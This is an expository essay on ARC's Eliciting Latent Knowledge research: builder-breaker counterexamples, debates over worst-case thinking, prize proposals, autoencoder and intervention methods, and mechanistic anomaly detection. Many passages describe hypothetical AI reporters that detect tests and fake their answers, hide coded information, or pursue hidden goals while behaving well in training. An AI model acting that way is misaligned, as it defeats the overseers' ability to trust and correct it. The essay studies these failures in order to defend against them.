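Christiano and colleagues conclude that the data strategies aren't enough without a regularizer or some other bias towards the direct translator. In *Prizes for ELK proposals* (2022), the Alignment Research Center goes further and tells contestants that they probably need to "open up the black box" by adding a loss term that depends on the model's structure and not only on its behavior.

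ARC presents this as a suspicion, with one possible exception. A builder might make it computationally hard to game a loss that depends only on behavior, probably by using the AI itself to help compute the loss. ARC would hold such proposals to a higher standard because the breaker has a very general reply, which is to suppose that the trained model deliberately chooses whatever output minimizes the loss. The builder must then explain why training wouldn't produce such a model, or why the method works even if it does.

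Abram Demski, who has written about the game as a tool for alignment research, reaches a similar view. Feedback that fits the behavior people want will also fit a precise model of the process that produces the feedback. Demski therefore expects that shaping neural networks properly will require losses that depend on their internals. A strong enough initial bias towards honest models could also solve the problem, but nobody had shown how to get one.

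### Why the game treats reading and training alike

In ARC's game the breaker also decides what the model's internals look like, so a loss that refers to them doesn't necessarily give the interpretability route an advantage, even though that route already examines them.

Suppose the builder gives up on training the model to report and proposes to read it with a linear probe. In one of ARC's illustrations, a translator finds out whether the diamond is in the room by testing whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal. Call them *u* and *v*, let each be 0 or 1, and suppose that no other variable carries the answer. A linear probe computes $s(u,v)=w_1u+w_2v+b$, and whatever its weights are,

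$$s(0,0)+s(1,1)=s(0,1)+s(1,0).$$

A working probe would need two positive scores on the left, where the variables are equal, and two negative scores on the right. No choice of weights can produce these scores, however much labeled data the builder collects.

A builder who prefers fine-tuning loses in the same test case if the training loss only allows reporters that compute a weighted sum. Either builder could switch to a method that tests whether pairs of variables are equal. The breaker could then describe a predictor in which the answer depends on three variables, or on a fixed fraction of all the variables. ARC's list of difficult test cases includes a predictor of unlimited size in which looking up one human concept requires reading a constant fraction of the network.

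A human researcher is more flexible than a fixed probe and might notice the equality. But to win the game, the builder would need a rule for recognizing the right relationship in any network the breaker could describe, and a training loss could use the same rule.

In the game, a builder gains nothing by switching between reading a model's internals and training it to report. One method could still work better than the other on existing networks, because they were produced by gradient descent, which wasn't designed to make them hard to read. Whether the game is a useful guide to those networks depends on the reasons for planning around the worst case.

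### The case for assuming the worst

ARC wants methods that work however large the models become and whatever they learn, mainly because it fears running out of time. A method that relies on people keeping up with an AI might fail soon after the AI overtakes them, and there may be little warning before the danger is close. If AI progress were very fast, nobody would have time to invent a replacement.

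ARC's other reason is speed. Researchers can reject many strategies on paper in the time it would take to implement one. They can also study problems that current models are too weak to display. ARC shares some of the common doubts about theoretical alignment research, where researchers often can't tell whether they are making progress. But it thinks its counterexamples provide that check, as proofs do in mathematics and experiments do in the empirical sciences.

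Buck Shlegeris, an alignment researcher whom ARC thanks for discussions of its report, distinguished several reasons for such pessimism in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021). The one closest to ARC's comes from cryptography. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, even though this is usually false, because a method that survives the assumption also works in easier conditions. They may also discover that no such method exists and that they must keep eavesdroppers out another way. One commenter on the post adds that the worst case is often much easier to reason about than a realistic one.

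Shlegeris limits this defense to researchers who are not yet convinced that their assumptions make the problem impossible. Christiano was not convinced of that in 2021. He gave perhaps a 50% chance that ELK could be solved in the worst case, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year that would change the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) picture of the problem. Christiano and his coauthors differed on these odds. They were optimistic in the report that by the end of 2022 ARC would have moved significantly closer either to a solution or to a clear understanding of why the problem was hard. ARC later turned to formal explanations of neural network behavior, which it saw as the most promising approach to the same agenda.

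Another of Shlegeris's arguments concerns where a researcher can make the most difference. Suppose humanity's chance of success, *P*, follows a logistic curve that rises with the amount of alignment progress *a* and falls with the difficulty of the problem *d*:

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-d)}},\qquad \frac{dP}{da}=P(1-P).$$

A little extra progress is worth the most when *P* is 50%, and about 25 times less when *P* is 1% or 99%. Researchers who think things will probably go well should therefore prepare for a world somewhat worse than they expect, while those who think things will probably go badly should prepare for a better one. This argument supports work on hard cases only for the first group, and even they have little reason to work on an almost hopeless case.

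### Possible failures and probable ones

Shlegeris's essay doesn't discuss ELK, but its distinction between a misaligned AI and gradient descent creates a difficulty for the breaker. A misaligned AI may search for any gap in its overseers' defenses, so closing only some of the gaps achieves little. Gradient descent doesn't look for ways to cause harm, so if half of the models that training might find are safe, developers have a 50% chance of getting a safe one. The breaker therefore has to consider how common bad models are, not merely whether they exist.

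In ARC's game, the breaker usually shows that a human simulator is consistent with the training data and that nothing rules it out. This shows that the strategy offers no guarantee, but not how likely training is to produce the simulator.

How often the reporter makes mistakes matters less once the vault begins to use it. The planner searches through many action sequences for one that people will approve, so it will tend to find any plan that the reporter wrongly describes as safe. A developer might reasonably take a chance on which reporter results from training, but shouldn't count on its mistakes being rare.

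A participant in ARC's prize contest later wrote that it seemed strange to discard a proposal because of a single counterexample, and more natural to rank proposals by how much they reduce the risk. The participant also asked what ARC would do if it still had no worst-case solution and very powerful AI were two years away.

Christiano and colleagues partly answer this in an appendix about what they would do if given a powerful AI with unrealistically little preparation. They would train many reporters with different data and regularizers, and treat an action as dangerous if any reporter detected tampering. A reporter that works in training but fails later has most likely failed by answering as a person would, so when reporters disagree, the alarming answer deserves more weight, even if only one gives it. This argument fails if developers train any reporter to be alarming or to disagree for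 the sake of variety.

ARC uses the game to choose what to research, but in an emergency it would still combine imperfect methods, including some that lose the game.

Demski thinks the game can also handle probabilities. The builder can argue that a strategy will probably work, stating the assumptions that make a counterexample unlikely, and the breaker can attack those assumptions. Demski regards the players as partners who guard against two opposite errors, accepting a bad plan and rejecting a good one. A useful breaker looks for a counterexample that rules out as many similar plans as possible.

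On this view, a counterexample is a possibility the builder's plan hasn't ruled out, not a prediction. Demski says the point of discussing AIs that seize control of their reward signal is only that training with rewards can't rule them out. Someone who reads a lot of alignment research might instead conclude that researchers are sure AIs trained this way will seize the signal. If a builder's plan relied on AIs doing so, the breaker would ask what happens if they don't.

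### What experiments could tell the builder

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, objected in a discussion with Demski that the game leads people to assume one speculative danger after another, until they are exploring "a tiny and contorted part of solution-space". Turner gave the hope for worst-case robustness as an example. Each counterexample persuades the builder to abandon a simple approach that might have worked.

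In Turner's example, developers first train a network on ordinary data and by imitation, then reward it for approaching a diamond. A breaker would object that the network might learn to pursue the reward itself. Turner conjectured that such a network would have a concept of diamonds before it had a detailed model of its own training. The early rewards would then strengthen the parts that respond to diamonds, so later rewards would do little to strengthen a competing motive.

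Researchers could investigate this today by finding, as Turner suggested, the concepts that influence the network's decisions before the rewards begin, and then watching how training changes their role. The example is about an agent's motives rather than a reporter's answers, but the human simulator raises the same issue. A builder could ask under which conditions ordinary training would produce a human simulator, instead of concluding that such training fails.

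Demski replied that the rules allow this. The builder can make Turner's argument in response to the breaker, and can run an experiment if the breaker identifies a testable assumption. Turner accepted the distinction, explaining that the complaint was about the game as Turner remembered people playing it. Turner also agreed that the main point was the game's focus on arguments when experiments could settle some of the uncertainty.

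They still disagreed about how much such experiments could show. Demski doubted that observations of today's networks would apply to far more capable ones. He also suspected that a large enough network would contain the unwanted solution from the start, alongside the wanted one. Turner answered that this argument would count against any loss function, even a perfect one.

The Alignment Research Center rejects an algorithm as soon as it sees a plausible story about how the algorithm eventually fails. It acknowledges that it "may completely miss strategies that exploit important structure in realistic ML models" as a result, but accepts this risk so that it can consider many ideas quickly.

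The recent findings about single neurons show how much the game could lead researchers to overlook. If most neurons in real language models have one recognizable function, a method that relies on this could work well in practice. Yet a breaker could defeat it in one move by describing a predictor whose neurons have no such function. Interpretability researchers start from existing networks, so they are much more likely to discover and use this kind of structure.

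The worst-case researcher can reply that nobody knows how long the structure will last. Larger models have so far kept readable neurons, which is some evidence that it will last. But no one has measured this in models that know many things their overseers can't check, which are the models where ELK matters most. A reasonable compromise is to use experiments to find which methods work now, and the breaker's test cases to decide which signs of failure to look for as models improve. ARC lists this as one benefit its theoretical work would have even without a complete solution.

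### The objection that the game is too optimistic

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute criticized ELK in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022). He expects a "sharp left turn", when an AI's abilities suddenly extend far beyond its training but its alignment does not. The essay discusses ELK through an imaginary conversation with the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, and Soares warns that it may misrepresent the people it discusses.

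In Soares's version, developers train a reporter alongside a growing AI, use it to notice when the AI begins to consider deception, and then train the bad behavior away. Soares sees two problems. The AI might gain new abilities by means other than gradient descent, much as humans have accumulated a lot of their knowledge in culture rather than genes, so further training might not correct it easily or quickly. The AI's concepts might also suddenly become unreadable to the reporter. Soares compares this to scanning the brains of mammals as they evolve. A scientist might decode the visual cortex and keep up with later changes, but lose track once the animals invent language and begin to think about abstract mathematics.

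A reporter that kept up with such an AI would also need to be very capable. Developers would then have to keep the reporter honest through its own sharp left turn, which Soares considers the same problem again. He concludes that ELK mostly assumes away the hard part by supposing that abilities grow through the slow process of gradient descent.

The same essay raises a similar doubt about interpretability. Soares strongly supports the research, but thinks it would solve the hard problem only if the tools still worked on difficult concepts after the sharp left turn. The tools would also have to give people enough understanding to direct the AI, and the AI's design would have to allow this. So the objection gives a developer no reason to prefer either reading a model's internals or training it to report.

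ARC's researchers replied that the essay misdescribed their aim. They want answers to narrow questions about what a plan will do. They don't plan to rely on asking an AI whether it is being deceptive, because it may not know. They intend ELK mainly to help define a goal that would be safe to pursue. Making sure that a trained AI actually pursues that goal is largely a separate problem, and they consider the sharp left turn part of that problem.

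Christiano found the criticism too vague to show why ELK should be hard. It seemed to mean either that people might fail to solve ELK, or that a model might gain knowledge by some means other than gradient descent and the reporter would have to track that knowledge too. Wentworth objected that Christiano's preference for concrete problems assumes that stating the problem faithfully isn't the hard part. Christiano answered that a problem can be concrete without being formal, as long as people can discuss particular examples in which particular approaches fail, and that ARC didn't yet have such examples for the sharp left turn.

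ARC had already considered the second possibility. Its report describes a predictor that, while working on a forecast, trains a smaller model to simulate some group of objects. That inner model may also contain latent knowledge, so the reporter has to solve a small version of ELK each time the predictor builds one. If developers reward the reporter only for matching human answers, it may learn to train inner reporters that do the same, so the human simulator problem recurs in the inner reporters.

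ARC had some rough ideas for dealing with this but postponed the problem because it didn't see how to solve the nested version before the simple one. It thought its emergency plan of using many reporters would almost certainly fail in large enough models that do this kind of learning or planning internally. It was also unsure how much of ELK its Bayes-net test cases covered, and thought solving them might remove 50% of the remaining difficulty or only 5%.

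## Penalizing the way a reporter computes its answers

Better data didn't separate the direct translator from the human simulator, because both could give the same answers to every question that people could label. ARC's builder next tries to separate them by how they compute those answers, which means specifying the penalty *R*(*r*, *M*). The training software has to calculate this penalty from the networks' internals, such as the size of the reporter's weights or which of the predictor's variables the reporter reads.

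Christiano and colleagues try five penalties. The breaker defeats all of them, but each makes the human simulator's task harder and narrows the range of situations in which training would produce a human simulator.

### Complexity and computation time

The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people see the world, plus a procedure for inference. The direct translator only has to store how the predictor represents each human concept, which seems simpler, so the first penalty is on the reporter's complexity. ARC's pseudocode measures complexity as the sum of the squares of the reporter's weights, though stopping training early would have a similar effect. A developer could increase the difference in complexity by training a separate reporter for one kind of question, such as where the diamonds are, because the translator would then need only a few concepts while the simulator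 would still need the entire human model.

The breaker responds with a bigger predictor. The simulator stays the same size because it depends only on the human model, but the translator grows as the predictor's variables get further from human concepts, with no obvious upper limit. ARC imagines asking how many people are in a room when the predictor reasons about molecules, then atoms, then fields. Each extra layer makes "person" harder to express. ARC admits that the example is unrealistic and that physics doesn't have endless layers, but other mismatches in concepts might have the same effect.

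The second penalty is on computation time. To answer even one question, the simulator must run inference over the human model, while the translator can look the answer up. This penalty also seems to fail when the predictor is large. If the predictor has 10<sup>13</sup> variables, looking up a single fact could mean reading a great many of them. But the simulator may need more computation too, because it has to make the best inference it can from the footage, and some inferences are very hard. The translator can reuse inference the predictor has already done, which may save more computation as the predictor grows.

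The breaker therefore has to assume that the training cases contain no inference problems hard enough to matter. ARC's extreme example of a hard problem is inferring the original text of an encrypted message, which would be prohibitively difficult. But the predictor might be unable to decrypt the message either, and then the translator would have nothing to look up. The builder needs problems that the predictor solves while making its forecast and that the simulator can't solve with little computation. ARC couldn't rule out a dataset with enough of these problems, and it found this counterexample much less discouraging than the earlier ones.

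### Reading the predictor too late

A predictor computes its variables in some order, and the forecast video comes last. A reporter that reads the finished video is suspicious, because an honest one should need only the earlier variables that represent the diamond itself. The third penalty adds the computation needed to produce everything the reporter reads, $C_M$, to the reporter's own computation, $C_r$:

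$$R = C_M(\text{variables read}) + C_r.$$

Without the second term, the reporter could read only the predictor's inputs and repeat all of the predictor's work without penalty. In ARC's pseudocode, the reporter receives the random numbers from which the predictor generated its internal state, but not the state itself. The reporter therefore has to recompute any variable it uses, and variables that come later in the order take more computation.

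Suppose a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond, and long afterwards the screen tears on camera. The direct translator can answer "no" as soon as the predictor has predicted the theft, but the human simulator can't do so until the predictor has predicted the tear, because its answer depends on whether a viewer would see the tear.

The breaker's robber works the other way round. It first tampers with the camera so well that no viewer will find a clue, and will take the diamond only if nobody can detect it. At that point, the predictor hasn't yet determined whether the diamond will be taken, but it already has enough information to determine what a viewer will believe. A reporter can therefore save time by answering "yes" as soon as it finds an argument that either the diamond will be safe or a viewer will think so. If this shortcut ever saves time on a training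 case, training may favor it.

This dishonest reporter sometimes looks for evidence about the real diamond, so it contains part of a direct translator. ARC reasoned that if the penalties were good enough, any reporter that scored well would have to combine direct translation with a few shortcuts. Imitative generalization might then recover the translator and the shortcuts separately, so people could keep only the translator. ARC put the chance of improving the penalties that much at less than 50%.

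### Reporters that fit only one predictor

The fourth penalty is the logarithm of the number of predictors that a reporter works with. A direct translator is specific to one predictor, so its answers become meaningless if someone rearranges that predictor's variables. The human simulator reads only the footage, so it works with any predictor that represents footage in the same way.

Nobody can count those predictors, so ARC's algorithm estimates how easy it is to find a simple one. Let $C(\theta,r)$ measure how implausible people find reporter *r*'s answers when the predictor has weights θ. With $\theta_M$ for the real predictor's weights and $\theta_r$ for the reporter's, the algorithm computes

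$$J(\theta)=C(\theta,r)+\lVert\theta\rVert^2,\qquad R=J(\theta_M)-\min_{\theta}J(\theta)+\lVert\theta_r\rVert^2.$$

A human simulator fits a much simpler predictor than the real one, so the difference between the first two terms is large. A direct translator determines a lot about the predictor it fits, so any alternative has to be nearly as complicated as the original and the difference is small. In effect, the translator's weights count towards describing the predictor. People have to judge patterns of answers over many videos, not just single answers, because otherwise the simplest predictor that fits any reporter is one that predicts with certainty that nothing interesting ever happens.

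To defeat this penalty, the breaker describes a reporter that memorizes a description of the predictor. Before each answer, the reporter checks one random detail of the predictor against that description. If the detail matches, it answers as a human simulator would, and if not, it answers with nonsense. This reporter works with only one predictor, so it scores as fully specific. Its only disadvantage is that it needs weights to store the description, and it needs few of them if the predictor is easy to describe.

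ARC's Game of Life world shows that a predictor can be easy to describe and still have an enormous number of variables. The predictor has one variable for every cell at every moment, so a world of 10,000 by 10,000 cells has 10<sup>11</sup> variables over 1,000 steps. The same rules set every variable: a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbors, a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three, and every other cell is dead at the next step. The bad reporter can store these rules in very little space and check that one random cell obeys them.

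The penalties on complexity and time also fail in this world. As the patterns that make up objects grow, the translator gets larger. It also gets slower, because it has to compare each pattern with the grid cell by cell. The inhabitants use a short table of seven kinds of thing. Two of these, "active" and "stable", are catch-all labels for whatever confuses them. One rule is that an active region becomes stable on 10% of steps. ARC assumes that the inhabitants' observations get coarser as the objects get larger. Their inference then grows more slowly than the patterns do, so for large enough objects, simulating an inhabitant is both simpler and faster than translating.

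The example leaves out the probabilities a predictor needs for the starting position. If the predictor's world contains people, these must include everything it knows about human psychology, which is hard to describe. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this added complexity makes the penalty work, since a human simulator accounts for the human part of the predictor just as well as a translator does, but they leave the question open.

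They also suggest a way to shorten the translator. The reporter could store a few facts about diamonds, such as that they are rare, hard and sparkly and come from the Earth's mantle, and then search for the arrangement of quarks that fits those facts. But the search may return a human simulator, which fits the same facts, unless the reporter can also specify what kind of function to exclude.

### A correlation that gives the simulator away

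A reporter that treats each video separately can beat the first four penalties. The fifth compares answers across many videos. A person might become suspicious if two plans are nearly identical but the reporter mentions tampering only in the one where it is obvious. ARC also gives a subtler example that uses probabilities.

Suppose a robber will take the diamond unless the vault stops the theft. On average, the vault's plans have a 1% chance of stopping the robber and a 1% chance of tampering with the sensors to make it look as if nothing happened, so the diamond looks safe about 2% of the time.

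Some plans have a certain property *X*, such as repeatedly accessing one location in memory. People can notice *X* but see nothing special in it. The predictor accounts for the fact that repeated access corrupts nearby memory, which is a first step towards corrupting the camera. Given *X*, it puts the chance of tampering at 49%, while people still put it at 1%. Both put the chance of stopping the robber at 1%. The predictor therefore predicts a 50% chance that the diamond will look safe, while people predict 2%.

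The human simulator begins with the predictor's forecast of the footage. In half of the forecasts the diamond is visibly gone, and the simulator reports neither tampering nor a safe diamond. In the other half the diamond looks safe, and a person would have two explanations that seemed equally likely, so the simulator gives each about 50%. Its overall probability of tampering is

$$P_{AI}(\text{looks safe}\mid X)\times P_H(\text{tampering}\mid X,\text{looks safe})=50\%\times 50\%=25\%.$$

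The same calculation gives 25% for a safe diamond. A person would expect both at once in 1% of 1% of cases, or 0.01%. This is about 0.5% of the cases in which the diamond looks safe, so the simulator's overall figure is 50% × 0.5%, or about 0.25%. Christiano and colleagues give 0.5%, apparently leaving out the last multiplication, but the conclusion is the same.

| Probability given *X* | Direct translator | Human simulator |
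|---|---|---|
| Tampering | 49% | 25% |
| Diamond safe | 1% | 25% |
| Both | 0.49% | About 0.25% |
| Both, if the two were independent | 0.49% | 6.25% |

The direct translator treats the two events as unrelated. The human simulator makes them almost exclusive, because once a person has one explanation for the footage, there is no need for the other. If people consider the events independent, some algebra shows how large the effect is:

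$$\frac{P_S(\text{both})}{P_S(\text{tampering})\,P_S(\text{safe})}=\frac{P_H(\text{looks safe}\mid X)}{P_{AI}(\text{looks safe}\mid X)}=\frac{2\%}{50\%}=\frac{1}{25},$$

where $P_S$ is the simulator's probability. The simulator is therefore easiest to catch where people are most wrong about what the camera will show. If people expect the diamond to look safe more often than it does, the ratio is above one and the correlation is positive. Running the reporter on many random inputs shows which kind of error people make, and so which correlation to penalize. In a real vault the two events might not be independent, since the vault may have the resources for only one of them, but the simulator's correlation would still be more negative than the translator's.

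The breaker's reporter starts with the human simulator's answers, looks for properties like *X* where those answers would produce a suspicious pattern, and shifts its probabilities the other way to hide the pattern, without changing the predicted footage. It can score better than the direct translator by adding correlations opposite to the ones the check penalizes.

To fake its answers, the reporter has to compute where people's forecasts are wrong. If that required running the predictor many times, answering honestly might take less computation. ARC's breaker supposes that a model of intermediate size finds most of the same mistakes. If the human model has size *N*, the intermediate one 2*N* and the predictor 10<sup>12</sup>*N*, a reporter could run the intermediate model a million times with a tiny fraction of the computation needed to run the predictor once.

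ARC called this argument far from conclusive. A reporter that doesn't know which other inputs the check will include has to prepare for a huge number of combinations, and there might be a check that takes far less work to pass by answering honestly than in any other way. ARC then looked for differences in *why* a reporter's answers are consistent, and other researchers tried consistency losses on language models.

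### What the prize entrants proposed

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) prize contest produced many more penalties of this kind. According to ARC's *ELK prize results*, 32 of the 197 proposals won prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, and another 24 received honorable mentions of $1,000. To win a prize, a proposal had to overcome every counterexample ARC had listed so far. ARC had already considered most of the approaches and had further counterexamples ready for the main types.

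The most popular winning idea was to reward a reporter for being useful to a second AI. In the usual version, the second AI tries to guess the predictor's activations from the reporter's answers. A human simulator's answers leave out hidden tampering, so they should be less helpful than a direct translator's.

But a reporter can be informative without being truthful. It could hide a code in its phrasing, or, when people can't check its answers, choose whichever ones carry the most information. Some entrants limited the choice of answers and required them to be consistent with each other. ARC replied that a reporter could still encode information in its answers about details the footage leaves open, such as what is happening on the far side of the Moon. Excluding irrelevant questions wouldn't be enough. When tampering is possible, the footage also leaves open whether it happened, so the reporter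 could use its answer to that question in the code.

Researchers have since built something very similar. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one language model, the verbalizer, to describe an activation *h* in a text *z*. A second model, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from the text, and training lowers the error

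$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert h-\text{reconstructor}(z)\rVert^2\big].$$

This loss doesn't require the text to be readable or even related to the activation's content. The researchers keep the text readable by first training the verbalizer to write summaries and then limiting how far later training can change its writing. The models' reconstruction scores start at 0.3 to 0.4 and end at 0.6 to 0.8, where 0 means guessing the average activation and 1 means perfect reconstruction. Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release.

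The explanations also contain false details. When the text is about a historical dynasty, for example, the explanation may name a king the text never mentions. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) measures how well reconstruction separates true accounts from false ones. The true account gave the better reconstruction in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other activations. It did so in only 56% to 64% of comparisons with fluent alternatives that changed one, two or four claims about the same activation, where chance is 50%. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a successful reconstruction shows only that the explanation contained enough information to reconstruct the activation.

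ARC's counterexample relies on this gap, although so far the gap has led to invented details and not to a secret code. More training doesn't reliably close it. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that as training went on, explanations predicted the model's behavior better but also included more unsupported details. They also show that two explanations can imply different ranges of possible activations and still get the same reward, because the reward depends on a single best guess. They propose a new objective that covers the whole range. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested the explanations on several auditing tasks, including revealing latent knowledge. Every score improved early in training, but some fell when training continued.

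#### Continuity

Another winning proposal would require small changes in the world to produce only small changes in the answers. Suppose there is a series of thefts in which the robber puts up a fake screen in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, and so on. By the tenth theft, the screen goes up between two frames of the video. The direct translator gives nearly the same answer about the ninth and tenth thefts, while the human simulator reports a theft in each of the first nine cases and a safe diamond in the tenth.

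To use this as a penalty, a developer needs to know when two worlds are similar. The obvious method is to find pairs of inputs that give the predictor similar activations, and penalize the reporter if its answers are far apart. The breaker describes a predictor that stores its knowledge as sentences. Inserting "not" hardly changes the activations but reverses the meaning, so an honest reporter's answer has to change sharply. Training the predictor to use a smoother representation may not help, since a slight change in a ball's momentum can put the ball somewhere quite different a few seconds later.

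#### Compressing the predictor's state

Other entrants wanted to withhold the information the reporter would need to simulate a person. A separate network compresses the predictor's state into a short summary, which must contain enough information to answer a large set of questions but not enough to reconstruct the footage. A human simulator needs the footage, so honest translation might be the only strategy left.

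The breaker moves the human simulator into the compressor. The compressor sees the full state, so it can work out what a person would believe and summarize only those beliefs in the shortest possible code. This summary is even shorter than an honest one because it leaves out everything that would mean nothing to a person. However, the obvious way to find the shortest code is to list every possible world, which would take far too much computation. The Alignment Research Center made the additional pessimistic assumption that a shortcut requiring little computation exists. It expected a real compressor to translate honestly in some places and imitate people in others.

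### Changing the answer and rerunning the network

Abram Demski won a prize for a proposal that uses the reporter to experiment on the predictor. A person picks a question and an answer different from the reporter's, such as that the door was open when the reporter says it was closed. The software finds the smallest change to the predictor's state that makes the reporter give the new answer, and recomputes everything that depends on the change. The reporter then answers other questions about the new state, and people judge whether the answers make sense together. For example, if the door is now open, the robber should be able to get in.

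This works best if each answer depends on a few fixed variables, which the software can change without disturbing the rest. A predictor might not be organized like that. If it keeps a list of claims about the world, a claim's position in the list may depend on which other facts the predictor detected first.

In that case, the breaker can describe a reporter that behaves well only during the test. The reporter monitors one fixed part of the predictor, which ARC calls the signal. If the signal looks normal, the reporter answers as a human simulator would. If someone has altered it, the reporter treats the alteration as a coded message, such as "suppose the door is open", and answers as a person would under that supposition. Altering the signal is a much smaller change than realistically changing the door, so the software chooses to alter the signal. The later answers are then fully consistent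 with each other, but they come from the simulated person and don't show how the predictor represents doors. The reporter that spot-checked its predictor for the fourth penalty also detected the test and behaved differently.

Interpretability researchers use a related test called an interchange intervention. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, defines it as fixing part of a model to the value it would have had on another input. The researcher uses this to test a hypothesis, in the form of a simple algorithm, about what that part represents. If the hypothesis is right, the model should give the same output after the intervention as the algorithm gives after the matching change.

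In a standard example, a sentence introduces Juana and Kristi and ends with "Kristi gave it to", so the next word should be "Juana". Researchers hypothesize that the model has a variable for the order of the names. If they replace that variable's value with its value from a sentence with the opposite order, the model should output "Kristi" instead. To find the variable, they use gradient descent to train a map that rearranges the activations into separate variables, until the swaps have the predicted effects.

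In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm can be matched to any network that solves the task if this map can be arbitrarily complicated. Two of the assumptions are that each layer keeps all the information about the input and that, for every output, some setting of the layer produces it. A complicated enough map can therefore detect a swap and set the layer to produce the answer the algorithm requires.

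Their experiments go further than the theorem by including networks that can't do the task. On the sentences with two names, complicated maps reached 100% accuracy on language models whose weights were still random. Such a model has learned nothing about names, so the map can't have found a variable for their order. In a model with 410 million parameters, which started to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, one of these maps scored almost perfectly at every stage of training.

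ARC's counterexample therefore applies to both uses of the test. If a developer uses the test as a training loss, gradient descent may produce a reporter that detects interventions and fakes their results. If a researcher uses it to choose an interpretation, the search may produce a map that does the same. Both methods select for high scores on altered activations, and a high score doesn't establish that the reporter or map reads the model correctly when the activations are unaltered.

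An intervention can still be good evidence if nobody has trained the reporter to pass it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried one much like Demski's proposal. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to write the second line of a rhyming couplet, the verbalizer's text suggested that the model planned to end with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit in the text to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. When the added difference was large enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". This succeeded only about half the time, and some of the lines came out garbled. But training had rewarded the verbalizer and reconstructor only for rebuilding activations, and the test was whether another model's output changed, so training gave neither an incentive to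 fake the result. That would no longer be true if developers added the success of such edits to the loss.

### The same formula as a loss and as a reading

These proposals support ARC's view of the two routes more directly than its original argument did, because researchers already use the same formula as a loss and as a way to read a model. Natural language autoencoders and the maps for interchange interventions are interpretability methods learned by gradient descent on a loss.

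The two routes also share the problem of choosing the penalty. Most researchers allow only linear maps, which is a strict limit on complexity. This limit was useful in the experiment with names, because linear maps came close to a perfect score only once the model had finished training. ARC's counterexample to the complexity penalty, a translation more complicated than a simulated human, didn't arise there. But the task was simple and the researchers already knew the answers. There is also strong evidence that models encode some concepts nonlinearly, and a linear map would miss these. Sutter and colleagues conclude that without the linear limit there is no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity. ARC faces the same choice when it sets λ and *R*.

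A researcher does have one advantage: they can keep some evidence out of the formula. That evidence must be of a different kind, because Sutter and colleagues scored their maps on fresh examples of the same test, and the maps for random networks still passed. The evidence against those maps was the networks' inability to do the task, which had played no part in fitting the maps.

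## Detecting when a prediction is made for an unusual reason

A human simulator can learn to pass a consistency check, so ARC suggests in an appendix to its 2021 report that developers examine why a reporter's answers are consistent. The explanation would mostly involve the predictor if the reporter is a direct translator, and the reporter's model of people if it is a human simulator.

ARC considered this its top candidate for solving ELK, and within a year it was working on almost nothing else. Christiano described the resulting plan, which he developed with ARC researcher Mark Xu, in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (November 2022). The plan no longer needs a reporter. It aims to find the usual reason why the predictor forecasts that a diamond will be visible, then check whether that reason also applies to a new forecast. In an interview with Filan (2023), Xu discussed the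 broader hope of detecting bad behavior without knowing in advance exactly what it looks like.

### The normal reason for a diamond on camera

The plan starts with clean data, meaning many situations in which the diamond appears to stay in the vault and really does. For these situations, the predictor forecasts a very specific pattern, in which millions of pixels form the image of a diamond, the views from several cameras are consistent with each other, and the image hardly changes over time.

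ARC wants a mechanistic explanation, which shows how these particular weights produce the pattern on these inputs. The explanation might be that a simple predictor treats a diamond as a basic object that persists, or that in a predictor that simulates physics, light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. The pattern can also be explained by training, which rewarded the predictor for matching a reality that contains such patterns, but that explanation would be equally true of a forecast that involved tampering.

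Now suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The picture stays the same even though the atoms have changed, so the usual explanation fails. The picture is stable because the robber studied the diamond and built a fake that reflects light in the same way. The explanation also fails if someone tampers with the camera, because it no longer records light from the vault.

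If a robber swapped the diamond for a replica, the camera would no longer show a diamond for the normal reason, even if the replica was perfect down to the last atom. Atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances can't dislodge them, but the swap is a huge disturbance that happens to leave the same arrangement. ARC suggests that if a robber's action left the diamond on camera for the normal reason, people could define that action as "not stealing the diamond".

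In general terms, let *f* be a function that runs a model on an input and returns a number, such as how strongly the model predicts a safe-looking diamond. Let *D* be the training set, and let *x\** be a new input. The task is to find how much of the difference

$$f(x^*)-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[f(x)]$$

comes from the mechanisms that make *f* vary on *D*, and how much comes from something new. ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection. Ordinary anomaly detection looks for strange inputs, but a model can process a strange input in its usual way or an ordinary one in an unusual way.

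The same method might catch a model that behaves well only as a strategy. ARC imagines a video predictor with the hidden goal of maximizing the number of paperclips. During training it predicts honestly in order to survive, so its outputs vary with its beliefs about the world. Once in use, it makes false predictions to help a robot rebellion, and its strategy determines what it outputs. If a detector could tell these mechanisms apart, developers could shut the model down and retrain it on the case that exposed it.

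### Explanations that are weaker than proofs

ARC wants what it calls a heuristic explanation, an argument from a model's weights that makes a behavior unsurprising without guaranteeing it. It doesn't seek a proof because nobody expects to prove, for example, that a complicated predictor will predict that diamonds stay in place.

ARC's *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) starts from a common habit in informal mathematics. If nothing is known about how two quantities *X* and *Y* are related, people estimate

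$$\mathbb{E}[XY]=\mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y].$$

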